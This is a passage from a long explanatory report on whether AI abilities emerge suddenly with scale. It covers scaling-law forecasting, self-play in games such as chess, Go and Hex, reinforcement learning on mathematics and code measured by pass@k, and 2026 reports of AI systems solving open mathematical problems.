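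The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it uses for each prediction. Before the jump, the relevant attention heads spread their weight over nearly all the earlier tokens. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the number to copy. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the version of the model saved just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could, so before the jump the model had already learned most of what the ability required apart from which tokens to attend to.

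They repeated the test on three other tasks, including working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. These are simple abilities in small models, and nobody has traced a jump in mathematical reasoning this way. The saved copies were up to 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous may have taken hundreds of steps. However, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model wrote.

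As in the quantization model, many such jumps at different moments can still add up to a smooth fall in overall loss.

### What researchers can predict in advance

Forecasting is easiest when an ability has already begun to appear. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change direction. With one change, or break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

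Here y is the error, x is the amount of data or another measure of scale, and a is the irreducible error. On logarithmic axes, and ignoring a, the curve is a straight line with slope −c₀ until x approaches d, where it bends to a slope of −(c₀ + c₁). A small value of f makes the bend sharp. When the researchers fitted the early part of a curve and predicted the rest, this formula beat four simpler ones on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

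The formula could not predict a sharp break in advance, though. For networks learning to add four-digit numbers, the break came at about 415 training examples, but Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only after including results from networks trained on at least 720. This is probably because a sharp break barely affects the curve beforehand. If f is 0.1, then at half the data needed to reach the break, (x/d)^(1/f) is only about 0.001. Even if the slope later steepens by 10, the break changes the reducible error at that point by about 0.1%. Ordinary variation between runs would hide this effect. Averaging over 1,000 runs for each amount of data, as Caballero and colleagues did, would be too expensive for a large language model.

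Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict abilities that had not yet appeared. They gave small models further training on examples of a task, known as fine-tuning, and found that these models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in the input. The more fine-tuning examples they used, the earlier the ability appeared. They described the loss at which it starts, E, as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

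E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

They fitted k, α and C to results from small models, then reduced D to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

In the main test, they fitted the formula to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. It predicted the loss at which each ability appears to within 0.1 of the true value on all four tasks. When they withheld the stronger of the small models, the forecasts still worked at up to 4.3 times as much computation on MMLU, 3.9 times on school mathematics, 2.3 times on judging whether sentences were grammatical, and 1.9 times on common-sense questions. By comparison, they report that OpenAI had forecast performance at 1,000 times as much computation for abilities that smaller models already showed.

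An error of 0.1 is also larger than it sounds. It is over three times the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose MMLU scores differed clearly. Snell and colleagues made one forecast beyond existing models, that LLaMA-2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. Checking it would require training a much larger LLaMA-2 on the same data.

Their method also worked for comparing datasets. Two series of open models differed only in their training text, and the second began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with loss measured on the same web pages for both. The fine-tuned small models predicted this order correctly. Loss therefore predicts ability well when the training mixture stays fixed, as it did for Du and colleagues, but less well when the mixture changes.

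More recent work puts more weight on uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes most methods for fitting a single curve, since extrapolation is inherently uncertain, and uses a Bayesian method instead. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both how likely a run is to learn an ability and how well it will perform if it does. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model of that size cannot learn the ability.

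### Whether a sudden gain is also a new ability

Much of the disagreement comes from using "emergent" to mean different things. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several definitions of an emergent ability, including an ability that a model has without explicit training for it and an ability that appears sharply and unpredictably.

Models can improve smoothly and still end up able to do something no smaller model could. In the example of the 20-token answer, a model that gets 80% of tokens right almost never gives a correct answer, while one that gets 98% right usually does, even though every step between them may be small and predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument affects how surprising this ability should be, but doesn't settle whether it is new.

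A sudden gain may also involve no new capability. When the retrained Qwen models abruptly began giving valid answers to multiple-choice questions, they were recovering an ability the original models already had. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests a stricter test, which is whether the larger model uses a qualitatively different mechanism from the smaller one. The attention patterns in the Pythia models come close to meeting this test. But ordinary text is full of repetition, so a model that learns to copy has learned something that appears many times in its data.

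Whether an ability extends beyond the training data is a separate question. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, single-layer networks of every width tested got perfect scores on numbers of familiar length but failed on longer ones. Nobody could have predicted this failure from their scores on the familiar lengths, whether those scores had risen smoothly or all at once.

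## What game-playing systems learn from more play, and where it stops

Researchers know exactly what a game-playing system was trained on, so they can more easily check whether an ability goes beyond the training data. A program that learns Go by playing against itself, for example, has seen only games of Go. Unlike web text, games also provide feedback that is always right, because the rules decide who won. In self-play, the data also get harder as the player improves, because its opponent is a copy of itself.

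### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the method. A network takes a position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a probability for each possible move, v is an estimate of the final result, and θ stands for the network's weights. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

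Before each move, AlphaZero searches ahead by trying out continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have worked well so far, but also moves it has seldom tried. The shares of attempts that went to each move form a new set of probabilities, π. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but in a search of 300 attempts the third move keeps leading to strong positions. The search might therefore try the moves 60, 30 and 210 times, making the new probabilities 20%, 10% and 70%. The search's probabilities are usually better than the network's because the search has looked further ahead.

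AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends, and the rules give the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the predicted result was. The second is the same kind of loss that language models use, but the network predicts the outcome of the search instead of the next word. In the example, this loss is 1.83 before training and would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The third term keeps the weights small. With the updated weights, the next search starts from better guesses, so it produces better games and targets.

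AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games it learned from. In a 100-game match it won 28 and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three games they studied, so they showed that one algorithm could learn all three but did not test whether learning one helps with another.

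### How strength grows with training

Elo ratings, best known from chess, turn a difference in rating into an expected score. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The best rating for a given amount of computation followed the formula

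Elo = 510 log₁₀ C − 430n − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and n is the width of the board. The line stops at zero, which stands for perfect play. Each extra row and column multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about 7. A formula fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well. Jones had wondered whether ratings would show spikes, which might mean that a network had suddenly grasped some key idea, but they rose smoothly. Hex has very simple rules, so other games might behave differently.

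Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar lines for Connect Four and for Pentago, a game of getting five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. They convert Elo into a playing strength, γ, with Elo = 400 log₁₀ γ. A straight line in Elo then becomes a power law in strength:

γ ∝ C^0.55 and γ ∝ N^0.88

The first relation applies to networks of the best size for their computation, and the second to networks with N parameters and ample training. The exponents were almost the same in both games. In Connect Four, the trend broke only when the programs came within about 10 points of perfect play. But the networks' loss on positions labelled by a perfect solver predicted their playing strength poorly.

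Most of the computation in these experiments was spent generating games, so the curves partly reflect the effect of more data. Neumann and Gros also cite simulated football players whose strength appears to grow roughly with the square root of the number of frames played.

Single-player video games are harder to study because points don't rise evenly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a player needs some ability to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore measure a player by the least computation that would train a network of any size to the same score. They call this intrinsic performance, I, and found that it follows

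I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

N is again the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of play, and the other letters are fitted constants. As with language models, extra data eventually stops helping a small network. The formula held for several video games, including a one-against-one version of Dota 2. It cannot predict the score of a run larger than any so far, because I is an amount of computation.

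Game-playing systems need far more play than people do to learn a game. Hilton and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million steps to average 20 points in StarPilot, about 10,000 times as many as a person needs. The gap is this large partly because a person already knows how to see. For Dota 2, where the program receives a structured description of the game instead of an image, they estimate a factor of 100 to 1,000.

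Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, adapted Elo ratings to single-player games. Two programs play the same levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. For each tenfold increase in computation, the ratings rose by 241 points in StarPilot and by 224 in Craftax, a game of fighting and exploration. The table converts these fits into the expected score of a program against a similar one with less training or a smaller network.

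| Game | Advantage | Expected score with twice as much | Expected score with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Computation | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Computation | 59% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Network size | 65% | 88% |
| StarPilot | Computation | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | Computation | 60% | 78% |

Zheng and colleagues tested their formula's predictions on runs with up to 100 times more computation than the runs used to fit it. In both games, the largest runs' ratings were about 80 points lower than predicted. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in computation raised the rating by only about 98 points, less than half of what the formula implies. Even so, the largest Craftax run scored 54.0%, compared with the previous best of 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier record used 4 billion.

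### When scaling makes a player worse

Larger networks sometimes play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks on Checkers and on Oware, a game of capturing pieces. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In both games the board empties during play, so many games pass through the same few late positions. The largest Oware networks became more accurate in these positions, which even an unguided search could handle, and less accurate in the openings, where good judgement matters more. During training, the largest network first improved at openings and then lost some of that improvement.

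The same experiments partly support the quantization model. The frequency of board positions followed a power law, and networks had lower error on common positions than on rare ones, even though the common ones were harder to analyse. However, the error changed smoothly with frequency, and the quantization model does not account for networks forgetting common skills.

Zheng and colleagues found a related problem in Craftax. Their programs first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter the dungeon and largely stopped fighting, because on the first level they could get in without it. The new skill replaced the old one, so it did not require a larger network. Over part of the range, a smaller network beat a larger one given the same computation because the smaller one could play more. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law will fit every game.

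### New skills within a game

A rising Elo rating doesn't show whether a player has learned something new or become more reliable at what it already did. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) makes this point and also reports the clearest example of new skills from more play. The researchers trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned one when they could see a hider. Neither team earned a reward for touching an object.

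At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb into the shelters using ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders had started dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before building. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had found that they could climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, because the simulation let players push themselves along while holding the box they stood on. The hiders then learned to lock every box first.

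The game and the reward stayed the same throughout, so these skills came from more play of one kind. Each new strategy also changed the problem for the other team, which gave the data variety that a fixed dataset lacks. When Baker and colleagues randomised the rooms and objects less, fewer of the stages appeared, so variety in the surroundings mattered too. They expect no further stages in this environment, however long training lasts.

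The skills were of little use for other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained the networks further on five new tasks in the same simulated world, such as counting objects that had moved behind a wall or placing boxes on marked spots. On three of the tasks, the networks learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher than both untrained networks and networks trained to explore. They learned to build a shelter a little more slowly than untrained networks, even though they had already done so millions of times.

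Chess offers evidence of knowledge that human players lacked. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts appear inside the network during training, although it never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

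v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t

at every step t. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal activations along the chosen line and the worse line. A vector that passes this test marks something that the chosen line has more of.

The researchers kept a concept only if it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero solve positions it had not seen, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for the concept better than human games did. In one of the resulting puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop only to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's pawns, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

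Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2.

That suggests self-play had found ideas that the best human players could learn but had not been using. The evidence is limited, because answers were counted as correct if they matched the move AlphaZero would play, and the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues compared the lessons with random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught its weaker version, but not when they taught the grandmasters. Testing a larger group, with half studying random positions, would show how much the concepts contributed.

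### Playing better than the players in the data

Chess also tests the claim that a system trained to copy people cannot surpass them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games on Lichess, a chess website. The networks did not play against themselves and were never told the rules. Each one learned only from games by players below a certain rating.

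Suppose that in every position, these players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six other moves 10% of the time. A network that imitates them perfectly will also choose the best move 40% of the time. But if it always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, it will choose the best move every time. In effect, it takes a vote among the players, and the best move wins because their mistakes are split among the other six.

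A parameter called temperature, τ, controls how strongly a network favours its most likely move. Usually, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ). If the best move has a probability of 40% and six others have 10% each, the best move stays at 40% at a temperature of 1, rises to 73% at 0.5, and approaches 100% near zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a network that samples at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best player in its data, while one with a low temperature sometimes can.

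In the experiment, networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where many players blunder. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning for the network trained on players rated up to 1000 by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by over 5 points in some positions.

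Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 network failed because its players made less varied choices. They found that in positions that occurred often in the data, players' choices became more alike as the rating limit rose. If most players make the same mistake, the most common move is wrong, and taking a vote makes play worse. The network may also have failed because the networks had to track the board from the written moves alone, and 1500 may be close to the best that networks of this size could do.

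Voting removes errors, but it will not find a move that none of the players ever considers, whereas AlphaZero's search might. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence of new abstract reasoning, but it does show that imitation can go beyond its source, as Finzi and colleagues' experiment with the partly hidden table also does.

### Weaknesses that more play leaves behind

Even an extremely strong Go program can lose to a poor player. KataGo is an open Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, and they won more than 97% of their games. These opponents won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, though they did not play Go well. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and expert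 human players learned to use it without a computer's help.

Self-play may leave such gaps because the program trains mainly on positions that arise in games against copies of itself. If neither side ever plays towards an unusual arrangement of stones, the network gets little practice at judging it, and another million similar games may hardly help. High average strength is therefore weak evidence that the program will play well in rare positions that an opponent can create on purpose.

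Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo still had the weakness after training against their attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that several defences, including repeated rounds of such training, stopped some known attacks but failed against newly trained opponents. The additional training data therefore fixed particular failures without giving the program a general understanding of the positions involved.

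### Training on many games

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats being skilled at one game and transferring that skill to another as separate achievements. The obvious way to try to get transfer is to train on many games.

The Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind (2023) took this approach furthest in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They extended XLand, a simulated world from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), so that it could generate over 10^40 different tasks. Each task has a goal, a landscape, objects, sometimes other players, and its own rules for what happens when objects meet. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The player often cannot see the rules and has to discover them by experiment.

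During training, the player attempted each task up to six times in a row and could remember its earlier attempts. It practised mainly on tasks at the edge of its ability, since most random tasks were too easy or too hard. The team then gave it new tasks that people had designed. With its weights fixed, it experimented, found a solution and refined it within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. It did better with richer training tasks, a larger network and a longer memory.

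The player learned how to learn a new game, which goes well beyond what AlphaZero did. But every task came from the same world, with the same controls and the same sorts of objects and rules, so its success doesn't show that it could learn chess.

More recent systems train on commercial games. *NitroGen* (2026) learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. In the best case, after further training on games it had not seen, it succeeded at 52% more tasks than a network trained from scratch, a relative gain equivalent to going from 30% to about 46%. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports scores near or above human level in most of a set of unfamiliar browser games, though it counts the best of at least five attempts. *D2E* (2025) tested whether a network could work out from a recording which keys a player was pressing. In an unseen shooting game, the network got 63% right,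 matching networks trained on individual games, but identifying keys is much easier than playing.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, to see whether games could improve their reasoning. The models' scores rose on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although the training contained no mathematics problems. Self-play also worked better on all eight tests than imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model. During training, the models began to calculate expected values more often in games, and similar reasoning appeared in their solutions to mathematics problems.

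These models' training data already included a great deal of mathematics, so the games may have strengthened habits learned from text. That would still be useful transfer, but it wouldn't show that training on noughts and crosses can produce mathematical ability in a network that has none.

*Stratagem* (2026) compared training on one game with training on several. Training on several games gave the best result on 6 of 9 tests, with especially large gains on competition mathematics. But one of the math competitions has only 30 questions, and the model trained on all the games got 20% of them right. One more correct answer would raise its score by more than 3 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that variety helps.

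An experimenter would have to fix the network's size and the total amount of play, and vary only the number of different games, to settle whether variety removes the narrowness. Raventós and colleagues did this with small regression tasks, and generated games would make it possible on a larger scale. *GameSmith* (2026) already uses synthesised games to scale up self-play. The test games should come from a different source and have different controls and kinds of rules, because a network could otherwise succeed by learning patterns specific to one game generator.

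If scores on such games kept rising as the number of training games grew, the added variety would be making the system less narrow. If scores rose only on new games from the same generator, training would have produced a specialist in a larger family of games. If the system were a language model, the experiment would also need a comparison model trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary text or puzzles. Researchers could also train opponents to exploit the resulting players, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, to test whether practice at many games fixes the weaknesses that self-play leaves in each one.

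## Does more practice on mathematics and code teach language models new skills?

As with Go, a computer can check results in mathematics and programming. It can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against tests. Developers therefore train language models on such problems by reinforcement learning, and as in self-play, the system makes its own training data. This training produced the reasoning models that did much better than their predecessors on ARC-AGI-1. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes the model reliable at problems it already solved occasionally.

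### Reinforcing what worked

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal of this training as making the following quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a problem, y is an attempt by a model with weights θ, and r is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 if it isn't. E is the average over problems and attempts.

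In GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If right attempts score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. After some rescaling, the algorithm makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

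As Patel pointed out to Sutton, reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. That is also why sceptics doubt that practice creates abilities.

### Counting many attempts

Researchers try to separate ability from reliability by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

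pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time. If further training raises its success rate to 90%, its score on a test that allows one attempt per problem will jump. But the model could already find the solution before that training, so the training may only have made it more reliable.

A trained model can even score lower than its base model, the same model before reinforcement learning, when both get many attempts at each problem. Imagine that a base model solves every problem in a test 5% of the time. After training, it solves 70% of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 63% and the base model 5%. But the trained model can never score above 70%, while the base model exceeds 70% with 24 attempts per problem and solves nearly every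 problem with 128.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion, before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better on every test set, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers found similar results in programming and in geometry problems with pictures. When they trained a model themselves, its success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

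A model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. This is less of a concern in programming, because a model can hardly pass a whole set of tests by luck. The researchers also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have written them, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

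Imitating a much stronger model did extend what a small model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. It solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. This fits the view that new abilities need new data. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, and the result doesn't show where its abilities came from.

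The experiment is good evidence that short training on ordinary problems mostly improves reliability. It provides less evidence about larger models, longer training, or problems the base model almost never solves. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time. They suggest that models may have explored too little, or may need tasks where they act and get responses over many turns.

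Pass@k can also make the difference between reliability and ability look sharper than it is. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. If training raises a model's chance of success from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the model has in practice gained an ability, even though its chance was never zero. Greater reliability on small steps can also let a model solve longer problems, just as a modest gain in accuracy per token can turn long answers from almost always wrong to usually right.

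### Longer training and unfamiliar combinations

Liu, Diao and colleagues tested longer training in *ProRL* (2025) by giving a 1.5-billion-parameter model more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it made. On some mathematics tests, though, the trained model solved no more problems than the starting model when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. The experiment changed both the variety of problems and the length of training, so it cannot show that longer practice on mathematics alone would have had the same effect.

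In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler task to see exactly what a model had learned. Each skill was a function that turns one string of letters into another. If f reversed a string and g doubled every letter, f would turn "cat" into "tac" and g would turn that into "ttaacc". The model first learned the individual functions. It then practised applying one function to the output of another through reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the correct final string.

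After this practice, the model could combine functions that it had never seen together. It could also handle chains of more than two functions, which it had not practised. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result, so the improvement did not come just from seeing the examples. In a post about the experiments, Yuan and colleagues describe another control, in which the model practised only single functions. It became excellent at them but still could not combine them.

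They also think the choice of test problems explains the pessimistic results. If a base model already solves most of the problems within a few hundred attempts, the test can reveal little new ability.

*Skill-Mix* left unclear how often a model's training text already contained the combinations in the test. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, avoids this uncertainty because the researchers generated all the training data themselves. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, which also let them check every step it wrote. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. When they instead trained the model to imitate its own correct attempts, it improved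 early and then stopped improving. In this setting, at least, reinforcement learning did more than make existing solutions reliable, though symbol replacement is very different from ordinary mathematics.

Other experiments show that this can easily fail. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve several small algebra problems in a row, using each result in the next. When the model had first learned to imitate examples with two parts, reinforcement learning taught it to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. According to the paper, this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

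The difficulty of the practice problems may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model correctly carries a result from one part to the next only 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It has a 57% chance of solving a two-part problem at least once in eight attempts. A five-part problem needs four such steps, so the model will succeed on average once in 10,000 attempts, and a group of eight attempts will almost never contain a success to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues let their model practise simple combinations, whereas the model in *Select and Improve* started with problems of at least three parts.

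*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models could combine skills to solve mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem needed both. This matches the control in which Yuan and colleagues' model practised only single functions. On problems that called for a different strategy from the one the models had practised, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks did improve the separate skills.

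More practice on the same isolated exercises therefore seems unlikely to teach a model to combine them. Practice on some combinations can teach it to handle others, provided it sometimes succeeds at the start. This supports the view that variety matters, but it also lends some support to the case for scale, because the model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment applied what it learned to longer chains than any it had practised.

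### From mathematics to other work

If practice on checkable problems improved a model's reasoning in general, developers would not need separate data for every profession. Yuan and colleagues found some such transfer. Learning to combine operations in one task helped their model combine operations in a quite different task, with no practice at combining them there, but the model already had to know the second task's basic operations. By analogy, practice at proofs might help a model make a legal argument, but only if it had already learned the relevant law from text.

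That is a hopeful reading of a small experiment. Nobody has to check whether a string is persuasive or whether a client will accept it, whereas the feedback in much ordinary work is late, ambiguous or missing. *Compositional Reasoning* extends its conclusion to systems that use tools such as databases and calendars, where the output of one step determines the next. But the paper offers this as a recommendation about what training data to collect, not as a test of transfer from mathematics.

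The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the recent mathematical results to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. But his claim is about the training method, and developers who used it in chip design or drug discovery might still have to build a new checker and a new set of problems for each field. In that case, one method would produce many abilities, but each would still depend on its own kind of data.

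### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a good test of whether a model's ability goes beyond its training data, because that data can't contain their solutions, whereas it may contain the answers to an exam. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's system had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have been given more than 3,700. A low success rate matters less in mathematics than in most fields, because a proof checker can pick out the successes. The most widely used checker is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

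Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the n variables satisfies all of them. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, said that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

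2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c will do. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, it is still 0.66 when n is 2^100. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. The result changes what mathematicians know and has no direct practical use.

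According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

OpenAI has disclosed less about two results in optimisation that it released on 24 November. One concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture said that any two corners of a polytope are joined by a path along its edges, with a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. OpenAI's model constructed counterexamples. The other result is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the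 input numbers have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the two big open problems in her field and notes that the smallest shape in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

The mathematician Gil Kalai organised open online collaborations on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture, a question about families of sets, in 2015. Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI settled both problems on the same day. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the company has not disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch result took, what it asked the model to do or how much people steered it.

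### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies precise limits on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. Yudkowsky's comment on the result, quoted by Mowshowitz, bears on whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That was a reasonable question about earlier results, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of very advanced AI, so nobody chose it as a test after seeing the result.

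Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a further check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms.

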